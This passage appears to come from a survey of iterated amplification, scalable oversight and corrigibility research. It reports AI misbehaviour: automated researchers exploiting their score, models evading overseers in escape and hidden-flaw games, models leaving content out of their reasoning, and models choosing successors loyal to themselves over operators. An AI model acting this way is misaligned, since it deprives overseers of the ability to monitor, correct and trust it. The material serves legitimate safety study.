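1. The overseer answered sampled questions with help from the learner, and the system recorded every decision.
2. A second network learned to imitate the overseer's decisions, meaning which simpler questions to ask and how to combine the answers.
3. This imitator worked with the learner to answer many more questions.
4. The learner trained on those answers, so that it could give them in one go.

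The learner began by answering at random. On the shuffling task, it first learned the results of 2 or 3 shuffles, which the overseer could work out without help. With those answers available, the learner could then learn the results of 4 to 7 shuffles, and so on up to 63. The researchers started with small versions of each task and moved to larger ones when the learner matched at least 85% of its training answers.

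The learner solved all five tasks. It needed slightly more training steps than a network trained on correct answers and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions from the overseer, depending on the task, because learning how to split a question took far fewer examples than learning to answer it directly. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

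The overseer in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, not a person. The results therefore show that training can be stable when a learner imitates a system built from itself, but they are not evidence that people can split up real questions well, or that a network could learn to imitate people who do.

Accuracy also fell slightly with depth. The learner was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system needed several correct answers from the level below. If training adds an error rate of e at each level of the shuffling task, and each answer depends on two from the level below, the error rates at the five levels are about e, 3e, 7e, 15e and 31e. With e at 0.1%, about 3% of the answers at the fifth level, which covers 32 to 63 shuffles, are wrong.

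### How errors grow, and voting as a remedy

Errors grow faster when an answer depends on more calls. If each call fails 1% of the time, independently, and one failure spoils the result, a system that makes ten calls fails 9.6% of the time. If distillation copies this system exactly, a new system that makes ten calls to the copy fails 63% of the time, and after one more round the system fails almost always.

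In practice a person would notice some of the bad answers. Christiano was most concerned about failures that are harder to contain, where a copy of the policy works against the person it is supposed to help. The proposed remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a policy into a system that fails less often than any one copy:

1. Sample three agents from the policy.
2. Let them discuss the problem, and have each propose an action.
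3. Have each agent vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each agent is bad with a small probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are bad is about 3ε², and the vote is then probably lost. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If that agent's proposal wins a fraction w of the time, then

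failure rate ≈ 3wε + 3ε²

If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, w is 1/3 and voting doesn't reduce the failure rate. If they always can, w is zero and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

The good agents must therefore be able to recognise good answers, even when a question has many. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers cannot agree that both are good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%.

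The agents must also have similar abilities. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could persuade them to vote for a proposal whose flaw they cannot see. Even if its own proposal never won, it could cause the worse of the other two to win.

The failures must also be independent, since voting does not help when all the copies fail on the same requests. For example, a persuasive argument might convince every copy to sabotage the work. Christiano suggests splitting each request into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. This can be partly tested, since Christiano estimates that ten people could check about 2 million random requests a year for ones that cause such failures.

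On long tasks, three agents may each begin a different sound plan, and choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that only that agent fully understands. The others need to learn enough of the plan to continue it if that agent later fails.

Voting can work extremely well when samples are independent and the model is usually right at every step of a task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. If each sample is correct 90% of the time and every error gives the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 9^k). With k = 8 this is about one in 43 million, so the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is about 98%. Without voting, the chance of completing even ten steps is only 35%.

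### Gaining capability and reliability together

Each round of the loop now has to include both amplification and voting. Suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10, and voting then turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε². A full round turns ε into

3·(10ε)² = 300ε²

which is lower than ε only if ε starts below 1/300.

| Starting failure rate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
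|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0027% | 0.00002% |
| 0.33% (1/300) | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.7% | 8.5% |

A policy that starts with a 0.1% failure rate soon becomes almost perfectly reliable, while one that starts at 0.5% soon becomes useless. A developer using this loop would therefore need to measure very low failure rates before the first round.

Imperfect voting makes the requirement stricter. If a lone bad agent wins a fraction w of the votes, a full round reduces the failure rate only if 30w + 300ε is below 1. For example, ε must start below 1/600 when w is 1/60, and no starting policy is reliable enough when w is above 1/30.

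Voting also costs capability, because agents that spend time arguing have less time for the problem itself. Suppose one application of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one application of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The loop can improve both if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up per unit of reliability regained, with reliability measured on a log scale. Suppose amplification adds 5 units of capability and multiplies failures by 10, while each vote removes 1 unit of capability and divides failures by 3. Reversing the increase in failures from one amplification then takes about 2.1 votes, which leaves a net gain of 2.9 units. If each vote removed 3 units, the votes would remove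 6.3 units in total, more than the 5 that amplification added.

If voting turns ε into 3ε², the condition is easier to meet when the policy is already reliable, because R is 1/(3ε), or about 33 when ε is 1% and 333 when it is 0.1%. Christiano thought a suitable amplification procedure was plausible but far from certain, and warned that without good reliability amplification, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach.

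### Letting the system define its own trusted distribution

In Christiano's loop, a person always decides how to use the copies, which may limit how capable the system can become. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, by Abram Demski, gives the current system a larger role by having it help supply the score and the trusted distribution that a quantilizer needs.

Here the quantilizer chooses among whole question-answering systems. People provide the first trusted distribution of these systems and the first scoring rule, and the quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction q. Distillation turns the result into a distribution that takes little compute to sample from. The next round samples two systems from this distribution. One provides a new trusted distribution and the other a new scoring rule, and the quantilizer runs again with both. Because the two systems are separate, neither judges itself.

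People can give feedback on how a system reasons as well as on its answers, and later systems can interpret this feedback less literally than the first scoring rule does. For example, if people object to a certain kind of reasoning, later scoring rules should penalise it even in cases nobody has listed. But a system amplified too early may dismiss new feedback as a mistake, so Demski suggests adding feedback between rounds and, early on, starting over with all of it included.

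Demski also doubts that the proposal is safe. Each round of quantilizing can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by 1/q, so the guarantee weakens with each round and eventually disappears. The guarantee could hold if each round improved the systems' ability to detect catastrophes enough to shrink the risk quickly. For example, if the first round carried a risk of 0.1% and the risk halved each round after that, the total would stay below 0.2%. Demski could not show that the risk would fall that quickly.

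A bad choice of trusted distribution or scoring rule can also affect later rounds, because the poor systems it produces supply the next round's inputs. Suppose 1% of the systems from the first round are poor, and one poor input always makes the resulting system poor. Five rounds later, each system depends on 32 systems from the first round, and the chance that at least one of them was poor is 27.5%.

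A third problem is that quantilizing may be a poor way to find good systems. Coherent systems with the wrong values may far outnumber those with the right values. If catastrophic systems make up a larger share of the trusted distribution than q, the bound on risk exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. One possible repair is to choose among small modifications of the current system, and to stop when none is clearly better. The trusted distribution then only has to make harmful modifications rare, which is easier than making good systems common.

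### What distillation loses

Even if amplification works perfectly, distillation may not copy everything. Cha and Cho show that distillation tends to keep common behaviour and drop rare behaviour. In one experiment, a model trained on data with eight clusters learned six of them, and a distilled version kept only four.

A developer who inspects only the distilled model's outputs can easily miss the loss, because the samples still look good. Their average log-probability under the true distribution stayed at −2.27. But the average log-probability that the model gave to real data fell from −2.01 to −2.96, making real data about 2.6 times less likely under the model, as a geometric average.

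If the distilled model becomes the next reference, the lost behaviour is hard to recover, like any behaviour that is rare in the reference. Cha and Cho therefore advise developers to train on preferences first and distil afterwards. Developers can follow this advice only once in iterated distillation and amplification, because it distils in every round. If each round of distillation squares the odds of a rare response, a response with a probability of 1% falls to about 0.01% after one round and to one in 96 million after two.

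This pruning can remove rare exploits along with rare good responses. But an overseer's rare responses may include its most important ones, such as a warning that most copies would omit. If pruning leaves no copy that gives the warning, amplification cannot recover it.

Distillation also discards the intermediate steps. In the 2018 experiments, the learner could find its own way to the amplified system's answers, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to differ from how the overseer had split up the questions. Discarding the steps makes the learner faster, but a person can no longer check each one. Whether the learner has kept the amplified system's aims is a separate problem.

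### Weak teachers and strong students

More recent experiments ask how well a weak overseer can train a stronger model. In the usual set-up, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes, researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples. They then train a larger model on these labels and compare it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers. The result is the performance gap recovered:

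PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

The large student model can exceed its teacher because it already has useful abilities from pretraining, which even imperfect labels can bring out. But it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical model, brief training on weak labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

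*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that when the data changed between training the teacher and using it, the student often performed worse than the teacher. The paper proposes combining several weak teachers and learning how much weight to give each, which beat the alternatives by more than 30% on the changed data. A policy that improves in rounds changes the data every round, so ordinary weak-to-strong training may be least reliable in this setting, which is also where developers would need it most.

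In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of chess puzzles. They used it to train a larger model, then made each student the teacher of the next until they reached 14 billion parameters. At each step, a small network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's answers were correct, and the student trained only on the answers rated most reliable.

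| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Directly from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

For the largest student, the chain of small steps between models added about 4 percentage points when the filter removed errors at each step, but only 1 point without the filter.

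The filtered chain also beat training on correct answers, but most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, so the result does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for direct training and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves.

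The filter needed puzzles with known solutions, so the chain had a source of truth other than the teachers, much as AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go. It worked on new datasets with the same kind of question but was less accurate on a different kind of task. A filter for questions whose answers no one can check would have to be built on easier questions and carry over to the harder ones.

AI systems can also improve the training method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days refining four existing methods for using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine copies and, in its headline, that the results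 vanished in production.

The copies could test their ideas against a score, which they sometimes exploited in ways Anthropic's researchers had not anticipated, so the experiment had the same weakness as training on a proxy reward. In a second study from August 2026, also titled *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. The best method against deception remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large, which is more encouraging for a developer who must choose safeguards before training the next policy.

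### Nested oversight

A weak overseer may also have to judge a model that is trying to evade it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds in this case. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next, and every check has to succeed.

They measure ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven. Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for how well it oversees and evades in a particular game. Suppose that both of the game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. If the final model is Δ points above the first overseer, and evaders are d points ahead of overseers of equal general ability, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

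[ 1 / (1 + 10^((d + Δ/n)/400)) ]^n

More steps make each check easier but add more checks that could fail. For a total gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Steps | Overseers 800 points ahead at equal ability (d = −800) | Neither side ahead (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 78% | under 0.001% |

About five steps are best when overseers have a large advantage over a policy of equal ability, but extra steps only make failure more likely when they have no advantage. Smaller steps therefore cannot make an oversight method work if it would fail when the overseer and the policy are equally capable.

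Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In the debate game, a judge decides between two opposing arguments. In another game, an overseer looks for a flaw that a model has deliberately hidden in a program, and in the last, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

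| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. But debate is promising in one respect, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. With hidden flaws in code, greater ability helped evaders more than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. In that case, a single step was the best choice beyond a certain gap.

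These figures are rough. The researchers calculated the success of a chain of oversight from single games instead of running the chain. They assumed that the steps were independent and that every model that passed its check could be fully trusted to oversee the next. The evaders were also following instructions to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

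## Whether alignment carries over from one step to the next

Nested oversight works only if people can trust each model that passes its check to oversee the next one. Iterated distillation and amplification depends on the same assumption, because each policy helps to train and judge its successor. The argument for the assumption has the form of a proof by induction. If A_0 is the first policy and A_n is the policy after n rounds, it runs as follows:

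1. A_0 is aligned, meaning that it does what its overseers want.
2. If A_n is aligned, then A_n and its overseer produce or approve A_{n+1} only if A_{n+1} is aligned.
3. Every policy in the series is therefore aligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "aligned" means the same thing in each. Good behaviour alone is not enough, because the second premise is about judgement. If A_5 never harms anyone but is easy to fool, it may approve a harmful A_6. So each policy has to behave well and recognise whether a more capable successor will behave well and be a good judge of the next policy.

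### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to Christiano that a policy may behave well only because it lacks power or has not found certain plans. A chatbot without access to bank accounts never steals from them, but this is no evidence that a successor with access wouldn't. Developers could test for this by giving a policy extra powers in a sealed environment, but they can only simulate powers they have thought of.

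One commenter described an AI system that is aligned except in its energy use, which starts at 1 watt and grows tenfold with each generation. After ten generations it uses 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. After nineteen it would need 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The fault is present from the start but does no harm for several generations, so an overseer who checks only whether the next policy is harmful will approve all the early steps. An overseer who plotted energy use against generation could see the problem by the third.

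Christiano used a stronger definition of "aligned", under which an aligned policy takes no unaligned actions and also assesses more capable policies in a way that preserves alignment, preserves the preservation of alignment, and so on. Armstrong accepted that this property passes from step to step but found it much less intuitive. The definition makes the second premise true almost automatically but makes the first harder to establish. Before the first round, people have to establish that A_0 will judge well, that whatever it approves will judge well, and so on along the series. Watching A_0 behave well cannot establish this. Asking it to assess more capable policies whose faults people already know would provide better evidence.

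Armstrong expected any definition of alignment to have one of four outcomes:

- Successors do not inherit the property, so the induction fails.
- The property already contains everything people want from an AI system. The induction works but adds nothing, because building A_0 was the whole problem.
- Successors inherit the property, but it is too narrow to make them safe.
- Successors inherit the property and it makes them safe, but only one or two steps are needed.

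Armstrong thought the first three were more likely. The fourth might occur if people had specified what they want except for a few particular problems, and then built a few levels of more intelligent systems, under strict constraints, to solve those problems. Another commenter replied that this list makes most sense if every policy pursues a fixed goal. A policy could instead recognise that it doesn't know how best to help people, ask them, and defer to their answers. Many rounds might then pass before it knew enough to act on its own conclusions.

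### The corrigibility basin

A policy of this kind is corrigible, meaning it is inclined to let people correct it and to help them do so. For example, it lets people switch it off and does not mislead them about its faults. In 2017 Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so that a policy that starts out close enough to corrigible will become more so with each generation.

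An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will probably keep the distortion or add to it. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

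The argument requires the tendency to correct errors to persist across generations, as a simple model shows. Suppose each generation adds one percentage point to the share of decisions that go against the overseer's wishes. If nothing corrects these errors, the share reaches 20% after twenty generations. If each generation first removes half of the errors it inherits, the share never exceeds 2%. But if correction weakens, so that the first generation removes 50% of inherited errors, the next 45%, and so on down to zero, the share reaches about 15% after twenty generations and keeps rising. A developer could easily miss the difference early on, because after five generations the share is 2.6%, compared with 1.9% when correction stays at full strength.

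The argument therefore assumes that the disposition to accept correction, or corrigibility, survives each step intact. Christiano expected it to survive because it requires little knowledge. A system can predict that people want the off button to work, or that they don't want it to lie to them, without an accurate model of human values. More capable systems should predict this better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that a system that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons and would not be a principle for it to reconsider.

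Christiano also acknowledged that a system that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values may resist as soon as those values differ slightly from the overseer's. Corrigibility learned from examples can also fail in unfamiliar situations, so developers need another safeguard for those cases. To test the central claim, developers could plant a small error in a policy, have that policy help train several successors, and measure whether the error and the willingness to accept correction shrink or grow.

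Even a perfectly corrigible system is limited by the judgment of the person who corrects it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that an overseer may also have a distorted view of their own values, for example if they refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. The overseer and the AI system then together form an agent with distorted preferences, which is the problem corrigibility was supposed to fix. The pair will end up with the right values only if there is a second basin of attraction around those values. That basin would also help systems that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

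One commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids making the wrong values permanent, because people can still change their minds. The essay's author answered that people who do not want to reconsider their beliefs could make them permanent anyway. This dispute is more about people than machines, and testing a policy would not settle it.

### Yudkowsky's challenges to amplification

Yudkowsky has also criticised capability amplification, mainly arguing that aligned parts do not always make an aligned whole. If good people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands the whole computation, their goodness has no effect on the result.

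Yudkowsky imagined a series of agents that each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He thought such a series could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, only by following procedures that none of the agents understood. In that case, none of them could tell whether the procedures served a good purpose.

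Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough, but thought that misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. The plan is to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This works only if people can divide difficult thinking into pieces that the agents can handle without running a powerful search that nobody understands. Christiano hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which the two had different expectations and running the experiment. The 2018 experiments described earlier do not settle it, because the researchers hand-wrote the rules for splitting up the questions.

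Another of Yudkowsky's challenges concerns hidden side effects. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have that person's aims and no others. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI system capable of exact imitation would already be dangerously powerful. An inexact imitation might seem human to everyone who tested it and still contain any fault that people cannot detect.

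Christiano did not expect exact imitation either, and relied on two other methods. A more capable overseer would inspect the policy's internal workings for harmful side effects, and developers would search for situations where the policy behaves worst. Christiano said that a convincing argument that either method was impossible would largely show that the approach was doomed.

Whether alignment carries over therefore depends mostly on the overseer's ability to find harm that a policy has hidden. Developers can test this ability by planting faults. Engels and colleagues estimated a discouragingly low success rate for overseers looking for flaws hidden in code. But those overseers examined the code, whereas Christiano wants an overseer that can also examine the model that wrote it.

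### Flaws that remain after testing

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that a corrigible system would let engineers find and fix its problems, but argues that they will run out of visible problems too soon. Engineers test a system while it has little control over anything, has learned little since training and has not thought much about its own aims. Once it passes every test, the remaining flaws will appear only later, perhaps after it has run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

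The essay compares this to designing a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders soon find and fix the leaks. But the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and a lake can't produce those stresses. So the builders have to estimate them, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately.

AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in very different situations. Their easiest fix is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, which may remove its cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. A corrigible system would try to help, but it too would be guessing about conditions it had not yet encountered.

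A commenter asked why the system could not report problems as they arose. The author agreed that it might when a change is gradual, as when the system slowly discovers how little its overseer knows. But the author expected many changes to be sudden, because a system that notices a habit working against its goals will usually drop it at once. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change habits they no longer endorse, and often lose religious faith in stages.

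The essay's case depends on how many flaws could pass every available test and still appear later. After working through possible flaws in several imagined designs, its author considers the approach almost certain to fail, but admits that deliberately looking for flaws can exaggerate the risk. Developers could get more direct evidence by repairing a fault in one model and then testing the repair in very different conditions, without further training. If such repairs usually held, the basin would be more plausible, though a model that recognised the test could still mislead the developers.

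### Traits that pass between models

No experiment has tested the whole inductive argument, but several have tested whether a trait in one model shrinks, persists or grows in its successors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs.

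When each new model started from a fresh copy of the original and imitated its predecessor, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs, where the models wrote documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12. When the researchers took one run in which superstitious optimism had grown and repeated it with only the random seed changed after the first model, none of the ten repeats showed the same growth.

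The results were different when Roe and colleagues used DPO and continued from the latest model each time. They labeled the latest model's responses as better than the original model's, as if users always preferred the newest version. They also updated the reference to the latest model in every round. Several traits grew stronger round after round, sometimes to an extreme, while the responses stayed fairly coherent. This growth almost disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

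The formula for repeated resets predicts this kind of growth, because each round shifts the policy further in the same direction. Roe and colleagues likewise found that small traits were most likely to grow when the reference was moved to each improved policy. Their evidence is limited because they used only twelve questions per trait and had a language model score the answers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also started each round of training from the latest model. Safe models became unsafe after repeated training on their own responses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer, while harmful compliance in the largest rose by 64 and 65 percentage points on two measures. An unrelated cue, "I like Owls", also made models less safe. These results contradict a simple version of the second premise, in which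 safe behaviour by the current model is enough to make its successor safe, but not the full premise, because nobody checked each successor before using it as the next teacher.

An overseer who did check might still miss a trait. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate lineages.

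The first model named an owl in every answer about animals. Its immediate successors did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the untrained model never did in 300 answers. The researchers also measured the trait by comparing each model's internal activity with that of the untrained model. By this measure, the trait was still 57.5% as strong in the tenth generation as in the first model.

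The behavioural and internal measures gave opposite results when the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. None of the tenth-generation models' 180 answers named an owl, but the internal trace was present for every question. When the researchers added the internal change from these models to the untrained model, that model named an owl in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only behaviour, and only without the system prompt, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

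Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears. The researchers also tracked only one harmless preference in one small model, and they chose two of the three lines because many outputs from those lines would pass the filter. They needed to know the trait in advance to find its internal trace.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) suggests that such transfer is fragile. The researchers found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. After training on the outputs of a model that favored wolves, one student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. The rate before training was 9%.

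*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by training a successor from a different base model. But a developer who improves one policy in small steps is always training a model closely related to its teacher, and hidden traits transfer most easily between such models.

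Christiano's basin also depends on what kind of successor a model would choose to build. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models about this before and after extra training on 1,200 short dialogues. The dialogues were about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, its goal, or its family of past and future versions. They contained no preferences or value judgements.

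The researchers then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and could decide whom the successor would follow. Before the extra training, the models chose the human operator 96% of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator 41% to 46% of the time and made the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. Models that identified with their exact parameters still chose the operator 85% of the time.

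The models only answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations and did not build anything. But their answers bear on the premise that corrigible systems will want corrigible successors. The models' stated choices about successors changed after training that included no preference about successors, so a developer cannot assume that a preference for corrigible successors will stay the same while other things change.

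### When to rely on AI systems

People have to decide when to let AI systems train and assess their successors without humans checking most of the work. Hao and Ho note that models already generate training data, evaluate saved versions and steer training runs for later models.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would have to be true before people moved to "full deference". This is the point at which AI systems do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects. By then, if the systems turned out to be seriously misaligned, people could no longer contain them.

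The systems would therefore have to do good work on open-ended problems where nobody can check the answer, which takes sound judgement as well as good intentions. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems need not be perfect, only aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. This extends Christiano's basin to cover judgement, because a corrigible system with poor judgement could still approve a dangerous successor. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less confident about how hard it is to reach.

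It recommends deferring first to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, and no more capable than the best human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning to secretly work against their developers. They could still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Developers can also hand over one kind of task at a time. For example, people could keep making strategic decisions after AI systems take over most alignment research.

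Keeping successors trustworthy takes effort beyond making them more capable. Redwood Research calls this extra effort a tax and measures it partly in time. If a project needs three months of extra safety work but a rival is only one month behind, its systems must gain time or take a greater risk. The analysis puts the chance that systems which start out good enough would manage with a small or moderate lead, such as a month, at perhaps more than 90%. This estimate is a personal judgement and applies only after developers have met the hardest condition.

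*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI systems that start out aligned will stay aligned. In its evolutionary model, people first favour aligned systems by controlling which ones survive. When that control ends, alignment lasts only if people still give aligned systems benefits that others do not get. If people treat all systems alike, the aligned ones gradually decline, and they decline faster when there are more AI generations per human generation. The model describes competing populations rather than a developer who chooses each successor, but a developer who deferred fully to the AI would also remove the human selection that had favoured alignment.

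Redwood Research assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests very misleading. Its argument depends heavily on this assumption, because developers would use those tests to decide when to defer. Vo and colleagues' models passed a behavioural test for a trait they still had, without intending to deceive.

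## Testing a step before accepting it, and deciding when to stop

Any single test can pass a faulty policy. A developer therefore needs several tests that miss different faults, and enough trials to catch rare failures, before making a new policy the next reference.

### Warning signs

The most direct measurement is a score from a judge not used in training, such as a panel of people or a model trained on separate comparisons. If the proxy reward rises faster than this score, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. The proxy and the judge may use different scales, so Wolf and colleagues first standardised the scores, treating two reward functions as equal if they ranked policies in the same order. They repeated the comparison every 300 training steps on 2,000 unseen instructions.

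The table shows several measurements for the three-response example, in which an exploit gradually displaces a good response. The held-out judge is assumed to score responses by their true reward. Diversity is the entropy of the responses, the average of log(1/π(y)), which is zero if the policy always gives the same response. The gradient is that of the average proxy reward for a policy with one parameter per response.

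| Round | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Diversity (nats) | Size of gradient | Chance that 1,000 samples miss the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.29 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | −0.40 | 1.47 | 0.56 | 0.14 | under 0.01% |
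| 7 | −4.74 | 6.26 | 0.72 | 0.35 | under 0.01% |

The gap opens at round 2, while the true reward is still rising, so a developer who watched it could stop in time. But the early gap would be hard to tell from noise, because only about three in 1,000 responses after round 2 are exploits. There would be no gap if the held-out judge shared the proxy's mistake.

In real training, policies often lose diversity when they are over-optimised, as happened when Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy in every round. But diversity can also rise while a policy gets worse. At round 7 in the table, the exploit makes up more than half of the responses, yet the policy is over twice as varied as the original.

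In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a growing gradient was a useful warning that a policy was learning to fool its judge with excess brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient could mislead if the proxy has a flat but incorrect maximum, although the researchers never saw this happen. In the table, the gradient falls by about half between rounds 3 and 4, just as the true reward starts to fall. Because the gradient jumps after each reference reset, a developer should compare it at the same point in each round.

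A high KL divergence from the last reference policy suggests that the step was too large. Comparing the divergence from the original reference policy with the sum of the divergences for each step shows whether the steps share a direction. Neither measurement shows whether that direction is good, and both can miss a rare exploit.

### Readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check this text for signs of an exploit. Long training may make the text less useful. If a program scores only the final answer, the reward doesn't encourage the policy to keep its reasoning in ordinary language. The penalty for moving away from the original reference does encourage this, but each reset weakens its effect. Penalising suspicious reasoning could make exploits harder to detect, because the policy might learn to leave out the suspicious text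 and keep using the exploit.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

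The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

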